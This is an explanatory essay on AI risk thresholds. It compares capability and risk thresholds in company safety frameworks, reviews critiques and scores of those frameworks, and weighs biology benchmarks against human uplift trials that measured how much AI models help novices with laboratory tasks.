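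Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. They thought a disaffected scientist with relevant training would be more likely to succeed with AI than an untrained person would. Harvard's Belfer Center, by contrast, considers lower barriers the most immediate danger. It says AI can substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire, removing informational barriers that had slowed inexperienced people.

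Other specialists consider both novices and experts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that AI was lowering some barriers for both groups. In the June 2025 preprint of their paper, Brent and McKelvey criticised existing benchmarks for overlooking help to people who were already skilled. Participants at a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) distinguished the risk of diffusion, in which more people gain dangerous abilities, from that of amplification, in which capable people gain greater ones. They thought these two risks made a single approach to governance difficult.

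A later RAND report also covers everyone from lone individuals to state-backed groups. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She was speaking about AI's abilities in biology generally, not about any company's framework. Brent and McKelvey are less hopeful. They wrote in their preprint that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to help.

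If severity alone decided the thresholds, companies would probably give trained scientists and funded teams at least as much attention as people with low skills, because scientists and funded teams are more likely to be capable of the worst attacks. Several companies do have thresholds for these more capable groups, but the Frontier Model Forum's members fully agreed on only one point, which concerned people with low skills.

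Companies may focus on novices partly for convenience, since recruiting science students for a trial is much easier than recruiting leading specialists or imitating a funded team that works for years. But the large number of potential novices is also a good reason to study them, and Anthropic said in 2025 that its focus on non-experts reflected advice from biodefence specialists. The focus on novices is consistent with both explanations, so CB-2 remains better evidence that severity matters, because it concerns a funded team, which is hard to test.

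### What evidence could settle the dispute

Both camps want better tests, but not the same ones. Brent and McKelvey want benchmarks that cover more of the guidance a user would need. Passing such a benchmark would not show that anyone could act on the model's guidance, so it would not satisfy Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. She wants researchers to observe how scientists use AI in their normal work. This would reveal more about practical obstacles, but scientists would be poor stand-ins for novices.

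There is also little historical evidence to settle the disagreement. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. She thinks this makes it hard to know whether knowledge is the real barrier. The *International AI Safety Report* says that governments and companies keep key evidence about malicious actors and their bottlenecks confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether companies have evidence that would justify their thresholds.

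A company has to choose its safeguards before it knows which specialists are right. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop novices even with a model's help, and a 20% chance that the model adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of an attack costing $100 billion. The expected cost is 0.2 × 0.01 × $100 billion, or $200 million a year. Safeguards that removed most of that cost for a few million dollars would be worth having, even though the company thinks they are probably unnecessary.

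This is why Ho and Berg could conclude that existing tests were not strong evidence of danger and still think Anthropic was largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. By the same calculation, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's warning about the downsides of safeguards becomes stronger as they become more restrictive. Blocking a narrow set of dangerous requests hinders legitimate scientists little, but keeping them away from a model's most useful biological abilities could delay treatments that save lives.

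## The case for stating thresholds as risk

To decide whether precautions against novices are justified, a company has to estimate how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. A capability threshold includes neither estimate. Some researchers therefore think a company should state how likely and how large a harm it will accept, rather than set thresholds by ability.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. It might bar a model from adding more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. They observed that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether a model could contribute to large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) made much the same criticism, that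 capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape.

### A limit on risk and a limit on ability

Suppose a company's risk threshold allows its model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 or more people. Its capability threshold allows the model to raise a novice's chance of succeeding at such an attack by at most 1 in 1,000. The added yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts per year multiplied by the rise in the chance of success.

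| Rise in a novice's chance of success | Attempts | Added yearly risk | Limit on ability | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | One every 10 years | 1 in 20,000 | Met | Met |
| 1 in 2,000 | One a year | 1 in 2,000 | Met | Exceeded |
| 1 in 2,000 | One a year, but safeguards deny help to nine attackers in ten | 1 in 20,000 | Met | Met |
| 1 in 500 | One every 50 years | 1 in 25,000 | Exceeded | Met |

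The model in the first three rows has the same ability in each, so it always meets the limit on ability. Whether it meets the limit on risk depends on how many people try to misuse it and how well the safeguards work. The last row shows the opposite error, in which a limit on ability restricts a model that adds little risk because hardly anyone would misuse it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend keeping capability thresholds but deriving them from risk. A company would first decide what risk it will accept, then trace how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would become too high. In the example, one attempt every 10 years would justify the limit of 1 in 1,000, but one attempt a year would require a limit ten times stricter.

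Stating thresholds as risk would also let a company compare them across domains. If all of them were stated in expected deaths or damage, the company could check whether its cyber threshold allowed far more harm than its biological one. Thresholds written separately for each domain may differ in this way unintentionally.

### How other industries set limits

Risk thresholds are common in industries where accidents can kill many people. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For a nuclear plant, the UK regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators must commonly keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly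 disproportionate to the benefit.

How strict a risk limit should be depends on how many hazards it covers. US rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which allows about the same total risk. To keep the total risk the same, an AI company with separate limits for biological and cyber risks would have to make each one stricter than a single limit covering both.

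These industries share no single figure that AI companies could adopt. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Choosing a figure also requires weighing possible deaths against benefits. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make that judgement, but encourage companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds.

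### What companies say about acceptable risk

Stelling and colleagues looked for such limits in the twelve published frameworks. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Their assessment, first published in December 2025, uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One researcher gave initial scores for governance and another for the other three areas, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

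| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and none stated a tolerance that combined severity with probability. xAI came fairly close by defining catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but it did not say what probability of such an event it would accept. Ten companies scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside their models, such as attackers becoming more capable, even though such changes can raise the risk when a model's ability stays the same.

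Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI partial credit for defining severe harm in deaths and dollars, but found that its capability thresholds are "not explicitly linked" to that definition. That finding is a little harsh, because OpenAI describes a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm. But OpenAI does not quantify the increase, so a reader cannot work out how much more likely thousands of deaths would have to become before a model counted as High.

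Stelling and colleagues also question the order in which OpenAI works. As they read it, OpenAI chooses which categories to track before it develops detailed threat models, so the threat models do not determine what it tracks. OpenAI could answer that a category must have a plausible route to severe harm to qualify. Stelling and colleagues also think OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable may be too strict, since the lack of a good test is not a reason to dismiss a danger.

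The scores are limited evidence. They cover what companies wrote, not what they do, and a company gets credit for having a threshold even if it is in the wrong place. SaferAI helped G42, which came third, write its framework. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

The low scores may reflect missing methods as much as a lack of will. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy good governance from older industries, but some methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

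A stated risk tolerance would also make it easier to notice when a company loosened its standards. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the cyber ones in July 2025. The final framework, published the following month, left them out. One version of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of a substantial acceleration in AI research, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for such changes. If either company had published the level of risk it accepted, outsiders could have asked whether the new wording still kept risk below that level.

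### The charge of unreasonable confidence

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more hostile version of this criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published the essay as the authors' own opinion. They reviewed five frameworks and found that none specified how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or set out a process for estimating that risk.

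Their main objection is that companies guard against each danger they can foresee but do not estimate the total risk. That total would include dangers nobody has thought of, safeguards that fail and tests that miss a dangerous ability. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has such an ability, and its test misses the ability one time in ten but never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, there is still about a 2.4% chance that the model has the ability (0.02 ÷ 0.82). A company that records only that the model is below the threshold treats that chance as zero.

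Collman and colleagues also object to Anthropic's decision to leave highly persuasive AI out of the commitments in its March 2025 policy. The company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Collman and colleagues argue that a well-supported estimate of low risk would have justified leaving it out, but a lack of understanding did not. If companies leave some dangers off their lists because they can't measure them, this is the strongest argument for risk thresholds. A company using capability thresholds can leave out a danger it has no test for, but if it has to estimate its total risk, that danger makes the estimate larger or less certain.

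The authors expect an honest estimate to show that the companies are being reckless. They predict this because they believe superintelligent AI would probably end in disaster, but their case for demanding an estimate doesn't depend on that belief. One objection is that critics would dispute any figures a company published. The authors reply that allowing such disputes is largely the point of publishing the figures.

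Part of the review is out of date because OpenAI has replaced the 2023 framework it covers, and Anthropic put probabilities on the threat from novel weapons in August 2026. But a company can estimate how likely a disaster is without stating how much of that risk it is willing to accept.

### Modelling cyber risk

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, show what a company would need in order to produce such estimates for cyberattacks. They criticize existing cyber thresholds for having moving baselines and vague wording, and for not specifying whether the model's user is a novice or an expert. They warn that a company may underestimate the risk if it tests without an expert. They also object that the thresholds place a model either over or under the line without giving a probability.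 In their view, companies focus too much on novel attacks and may overlook gradual improvements in common ones.

Putting a number in a threshold does not necessarily fix these problems. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important cyber tasks, a figure the company later dropped. An evaluator could have measured the productivity gain, but the result would not have shown how much damage to expect.

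Jackson and colleagues propose modelling the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has several possible states, each with a probability, and the links specify how the state of one variable changes the probabilities of another. In a model of phishing, for example, the quality of AI-written messages might affect how many people they deceive, which would affect how much money victims lose. Analysts set the starting probabilities using incident data, test results and expert judgement. When a new AI model writes better messages, they update that variable and recalculate the expected losses.

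When thresholds are stated as risk, a capability test result is evidence about one variable in the threat model and does not decide the outcome by itself. In principle, analysts can then use the threat model to see which variables affect the result most and develop tests for those.

The paper applies this approach to phishing but does not propose a definitive threshold. It acknowledges that data on AI-enabled attacks is scarce, that experts disagree, and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. A network also becomes obsolete unless somebody updates it. Even a perfect one would not settle how much risk is intolerable, which the paper treats as a question for society.

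### Whether the estimates are good enough

The companies mainly reply that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm, but calls them "currently challenging to implement". Aviation regulators can rely on long records and well-understood kinds of failure, while AI companies have little historical data, may face unprecedented failures, and have to predict how people will use their models. The Forum says risk thresholds could become a more direct basis for decisions if estimates improve.

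Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons runs from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, so the top of the range is 400 times the bottom. If Anthropic had set its limit at 1 in 1,000 per decade, the estimate could not have shown whether the risk was above or below it. A wide range can still settle some cases. This one puts the risk below a limit of 1 in 10 and above a limit of 1 in a million.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these difficulties. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that concern companies have not happened. Risk models also cover only some of the possible scenarios, so many may give only a lower bound on the risk. This is a serious weakness for a threshold, because a company needs an upper bound to show that an AI model is safe.

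Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Accounting for these links quickly becomes complicated, because 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45. The participants doubted that more detailed models were worth building with such poor data.

Measurability can also distort a risk estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that when analysts develop scenarios separately from their calculations, the available data may determine what they quantify. So a company could replace its capability thresholds with risk thresholds and still give the most weight to whatever it has data on.

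These are good reasons not to let a single estimate decide whether a company releases a model, but weaker reasons not to make an estimate at all. A company that sets a capability threshold already makes assumptions about how many people would misuse a model and how much harm they would do, and leaving out the figures only makes those assumptions harder to see. Rough risk models can also help compare safeguards. According to the workshop paper, two risk models might give very different estimates of expected damage and still show that the same safeguards would reduce it most.

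Koessler and colleagues similarly would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them until estimates become more reliable. A company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more thorough tests. They also warn that a strict limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. Regulators could counter this by checking the estimates or requiring companies to have different outside assessors estimate different parts of a scenario.

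### Risk Reports and the word "low"

Anthropic's Risk Reports may offer a middle course. They rate the danger that remains after safeguards in words such as "very low". These ratings cover much of what a capability threshold leaves out, and they are no more precise than the evidence allows.

Koessler and colleagues accept that a risk threshold can be verbal, and give "only proceed if risk is deemed low" as an example. But they note that regulators very rarely use such wording. One reader might take "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance per year and another 1 in 100,000. In their January white paper, Jackson and colleagues add that labels like these depend on subjective interpretation and are too coarse to show small changes. If one model posed three times the risk of the previous one, both could still be rated "low".

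For the reports to work as a risk threshold, Anthropic would also have to say in advance which rating would make it hold a model back. It could keep the verbal ratings and attach a range of probabilities and a size of harm to each, as risk managers in other industries often do. The ranges it has already published for novel weapons could supply some of these definitions. Without such definitions, the reports help explain a decision better than a capability threshold does, but they don't constrain it any more.

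### Triggers set outside the labs

Whatever unit a company uses, it still sets the limit and judges whether a model has exceeded it. Laws have done little to change this. California's definition of catastrophic risk specifies an amount of harm but no numerical probability. The EU Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" methods to estimate and model risk but, as the workshop paper points out, does not define them.

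Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants triggers that do not depend on a company's judgement. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when he had to decide whether to alert the president to a fatal case of influenza in Cambodia. His team had already set the trigger as sustained spread between people. They found no sign of it, so he advised against an alert. The rule was meant to prevent both a false alarm and a failure to act.

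Panjabi argues that, for both AI and biology, officials should agree on an observable event and a response before the event happens. He criticises the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in autumn 2026 because it largely lets the companies decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

His triggers concern what people do with AI, not whether a model can answer a dangerous question. One is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. Another is proof that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Both directly address the dispute over tacit knowledge, and a high benchmark score would not be enough to meet either.

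But such evidence may arrive late. If it came from a real case of misuse, somebody would already have the ability that the trigger was supposed to warn about. Controlled trials could provide it earlier. Some of Panjabi's proposed responses, such as independent testing before release, would also have to be in place before a trigger is met, because officials might not otherwise learn that it had been.

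In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report from December 2026, Berke, Haydon and colleagues propose an "if-then" scheme for AI tools built for biological research. The scheme links specific hazardous capabilities to policy responses and includes steps governments can take before the capabilities appear. Berke and colleagues argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools, and that current rules cannot respond to new capabilities in near real time.

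The report's title refers to risk thresholds, but its scheme starts from what a tool can do, as the companies' own thresholds do. The main difference is that policymakers would plan the response, which could extend beyond one developer's products. This would make it harder for a company to move a threshold as its models approached it. Policymakers would still need a way to tell when a tool had gained a capability, and Panjabi's triggers also work only if someone can observe them.

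## Whether test scores predict help in practice

Benchmarks are cheap to run, but they do not measure uplift, which thresholds such as Anthropic's CB-1 depend on. Researchers have now run several trials in which people attempted biological tasks with and without AI. Some of these trials used models that had already beaten experts on benchmarks, so their results can be used to check how much practical help comes with a high score.

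### What the benchmarks measure

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting, or working out why laboratory work has gone wrong. According to Ho and Berg, its questions often include images and draw on tacit knowledge, and the answers should be impossible to find online. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks out every true one.

This scoring rule lowers everyone's scores and makes the gaps between them look wider. Suppose a question has six statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time. The chance of getting the whole question right is 0.78 to the sixth power, or about 22%, which is what virologists averaged on questions in their own specialities. A model that judged 91% of the statements correctly would score 57%.

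The table applies this calculation to published scores. The novices' scores come from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, and the two Claude models' scores come from *Section 2*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Who answered | Whole questions right | Statements right, if every question had six |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5% | 61% |
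| Virologists with the internet | 22% | 78% |
| Novices with AI models of mid-2025 | 28% | 81% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 48% | 89% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 57% | 91% |

Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high as the virologists, but on these assumptions the difference on each statement is 13 percentage points. The VCT can still measure progress, and Anthropic was using it in June 2026 to judge Claude Mythos 5 against CB-1.

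ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse. It uses published laboratory procedures with errors inserted, and the model has to identify what is wrong. Ho and Berg doubt that these artificial errors resemble real ones, and add that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. By June 2025, they considered that the parts of LAB-Bench companies used were largely saturated.

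OpenAI uses a harder version of ProtocolQA, in which the model writes an answer instead of choosing one from a list. It reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on this version, below an expert baseline of 54%. So a company could report that its model had passed the experts or still trailed them, depending on which format it used for the same questions.

BioLP-bench tests whether a model can detect errors inserted into laboratory procedures, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a paper introducing a benchmark based on scientists' real requests to AI agents. Human experts scored about 38%, and leading models had passed that score by 2025.

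### People answering the same questions

Letting people answer a benchmark's questions with a model's help is the smallest step from the benchmark towards practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Some could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models, while the rest had only the internet. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

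Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, a large effect and a far clearer one than most trials in this field have found. The paper describes the gain in accuracy as 4.16-fold, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer.

With AI, the novices scored higher than the virologists' average on the VCT. But only ten people took the written tests, and the virologists had no more than 30 minutes for each question, which weakens the comparison. The novices also had trouble judging what the models told them. When those with AI were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

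The models usually scored higher alone than the novices did when using them, so the novices failed to use some of the models' ability even before any physical work was involved. AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks, for which both groups of novices had received the key scientific paper. This suggests that the models may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding the right information. However, the lack of a clear difference is a less reliable result because the instructions contained mistakes and the models sometimes refused to help.

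### Written plans

Other trials have asked people to write a plan for an attack, which covers more of a threat model than separate questions do. In RAND's 2024 red-team exercise, 36 people with varying expertise worked in teams of three, using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two chatbots from 2023. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were with and without a chatbot. The chatbots had safeguards and often refused to help, so the exercise provides little evidence about what the same models could have done without safeguards, and none about current models.

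OpenAI's 2024 study gave 50 biology experts and 50 students access to the internet, and gave half of the participants a version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards as well. GPT-4 raised accuracy more for the experts (0.88 points on a ten-point scale) than for the students (0.25 points), but neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic's 2025 trial used much stronger models. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other companies it reviewed, although Meta had run one for its Llama 3 model.

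The reported gain with Claude Opus 4 was 2.53-fold. Ho and Berg give the internet group's baseline as 25%, so the group with Claude would have averaged about 63%. The groups were so small that one or two unusually able participants could have changed the averages noticeably.

Anthropic had said that a fivefold gain would indicate significant additional risk. Ho and Berg point out that a fivefold gain from the 25% baseline would be a score of 125%. If scores could not exceed 100%, the largest possible gain was fourfold, and no model could have reached the warning level. A 2.53-fold gain would then be much less reassuring than it might look against a limit of five. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warning level made sense.

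A better plan also need not be a workable one, because a single serious mistake can still ruin it.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of LLM help with practical laboratory work. Most of the researchers work for Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted a series of safe tasks that modelled how someone might make a virus.

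Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

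With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from those models but only weak evidence against a modest one.

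There were signs of a modest effect. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. On one core task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

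Participants in the trial received a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous effort, so the barriers to a real attempt are higher. But they had only eight weeks and were not allowed to study at home, while a determined person could keep going for longer. Ho and Berg had predicted in 2025 that laboratory trials could mislead in both directions for reasons like these.

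The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the companies that made the models, was one of the study's two funders. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it, and Hong and colleagues registered their main measure of success in advance, so a funder had little room to influence the result.

The on-screen, planning and laboratory trials all used models from the same period, so differences between the trials' results should mostly reflect the tasks and participants rather than progress in AI.

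| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| All on-screen tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% | 3.4 |
| Written plan | 25% | About 63% | 2.5 |
| Typical laboratory task | Combined estimate only | Combined estimate only | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.6) |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 (0.2 to 2.6) |

The percentages for questions and plans are scores, while those for the laboratory are the share of people who succeeded. Despite this difference, the benefit was largest on the test that most resembled a benchmark and smallest in the laboratory.

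The result surprised experts in the field. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what percentage of the group with AI would complete the core tasks. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 27%. The virologists were the least accurate, at 40%, and the superforecasters the most accurate, at 16%. Laboratory experience evidently did not help the virologists judge how much a novice could do with a capable model.

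### Why the models helped so little

Some of the evidence suggests that the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the manual skill to follow it, which would fit the sceptics' side of the dispute over tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, found that much of the advice was wrong. It examined one core task in which participants had to choose the right materials before they did anything by hand. This choice required only analysis on a computer, so a model should have been able to help.

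In the original data, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials asked for the correct ones, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) completed the task. This made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. When Rodriguez and colleagues read the participants' notebooks, they found that many had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their final attempt with the right materials and method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

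If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Only 4 people with AI completed all three, so at least 8 of the 12 who completed this one failed at another.

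The reanalysis weakens the case that the benchmarks predict practical help in one respect. The models already outperformed virologists on the VCT, but they failed to help novices with a step that required no physical skill. Part of the gap between scores and help therefore came from the models' failure to give correct advice on an unfamiliar problem to someone who could not ask about it precisely.

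Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a picture can show a problem that a beginner cannot describe. But in the task that Hong and colleagues analysed, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were no more likely to succeed, so encouraging people to use AI more might not have helped.

### What newer models may change

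The laboratory trial covers Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and other models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. The strongest models in December 2026 are far more capable. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the participants' transcripts and handled poorly worded questions much better. They expect a future trial to find more uplift.

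The forecasters expected only slow improvement. Parry and colleagues report that, after learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of a group with AI would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if somebody repeated it in 2030. The forecasters may have overcorrected, because their first predictions were far too high.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview in two further uplift trials, one on a detailed virology procedure and one on a catastrophic scenario. Participants in the first trial averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, according to *Section 2*. Nobody produced a complete procedure. In the second trial, graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of AI.

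These results suggest that newer models generally help more, though people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with its predecessor. Since one critical failure may be enough to ruin an attempt, a fall in the average from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 could leave the chance of success close to zero. A further fall to zero would matter much more, but a company that watched only the average might miss this difference.

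Current models also look less capable on benchmarks that are closer to real laboratory work. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked AI agents to choose the next step. (LabBench comes from the company Gamow Labs and is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench.) GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. A perfect score is not a realistic standard, because a good scientist might sometimes have disagreed with the laboratory's choice.

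The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint often showed that an agent had the necessary knowledge. A trained scientist might supply such a hint without thinking about it, but a novice usually could not. A model with a given benchmark score could therefore be much more useful to the scientist than to the novice.

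OpenAI has also moved towards tests that use messier data. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. The company says older benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, so they may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

### Why a low score means more than a high one

Ho and Berg find that biology benchmarks can be used to rule out a dangerous capability, because a low score is reassuring, but that a high score is ambiguous. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model would give novices substantial practical help. Suppose also that a model that would give such help passes the benchmark 98% of the time, and that a model that wouldn't still passes 60% of the time, because it can answer questions without being much use in a laboratory. If the company's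 model fails, the chance that it would give substantial help falls from 20% to about 1%, whereas if it passes, the chance rises only to 29%.

METR (2026) notes that models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks. Few of these tests can therefore still help rule out dangerous capabilities. A harder benchmark could do so only until models passed it too.

SecureBio, which developed the VCT, accepts in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that scores can understate a model's ability, for example because better tools or extra training would raise them. It adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly restricting a safe one. Scores can also overstate ability if the answers have leaked into a model's training data.

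SecureBio nevertheless defends benchmarks by comparing them with the realistic alternatives. It ranks evidence from weakest to strongest: arguments from first principles, benchmarks and similar tests, laboratory trials, and actual incidents. Before good benchmarks existed, much of the debate depended on interviews, demonstrations and comparisons with past weapons programmes. A benchmark at least lets people who disagree examine the same result, and it can reveal small differences between models.

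SecureBio also argues that benchmarks cost less than trials. It estimates that developing a benchmark takes tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a large enough trial, and that running it on another model costs a fraction of that. METR's figures, from a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial, are less favourable to benchmarks. The trial cost $1.9 million, while the VCT cost an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. METR adds that models often beat new benchmarks within months, so the cost per year of useful results may be similar.

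Creating a good benchmark can be as expensive as running a trial, but a company can then apply it to every new model. During the eight-week laboratory trial, AI companies released four new frontier models. Running a trial that long for each model would delay a company's releases. METR instead proposes pooled trials about twice a year, with benchmarks in between. This would work only for models whose safeguards the company can tighten after release, which excludes models that anyone can download.

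Researchers could also combine the two methods. SecureBio wants them to identify where models failed to help participants in a trial, then test newer models on the same difficulties. If the benchmark results matched those of later trials, researchers could use them to estimate practical help with less effort than a trial. The work by Rodriguez and colleagues is an early example, but one trial with nine complete successes provides too little data to calibrate a benchmark.

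This argument supports using benchmarks between trials more than it supports letting a benchmark score decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. SecureBio itself ranks laboratory trials above benchmarks. When models already outscore experts and there is no recent trial, a company has evidence that they could plausibly help, but little evidence of how much.

### Whose success a score can predict

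Benchmark scores predict fairly well whether AI will help a novice with work on a computer, although they overstate how much of the model's ability the novice will use. They are much less reliable for predicting whether the novice will succeed in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Most of CB-1 therefore remains untested even when a model has a very high VCT score.

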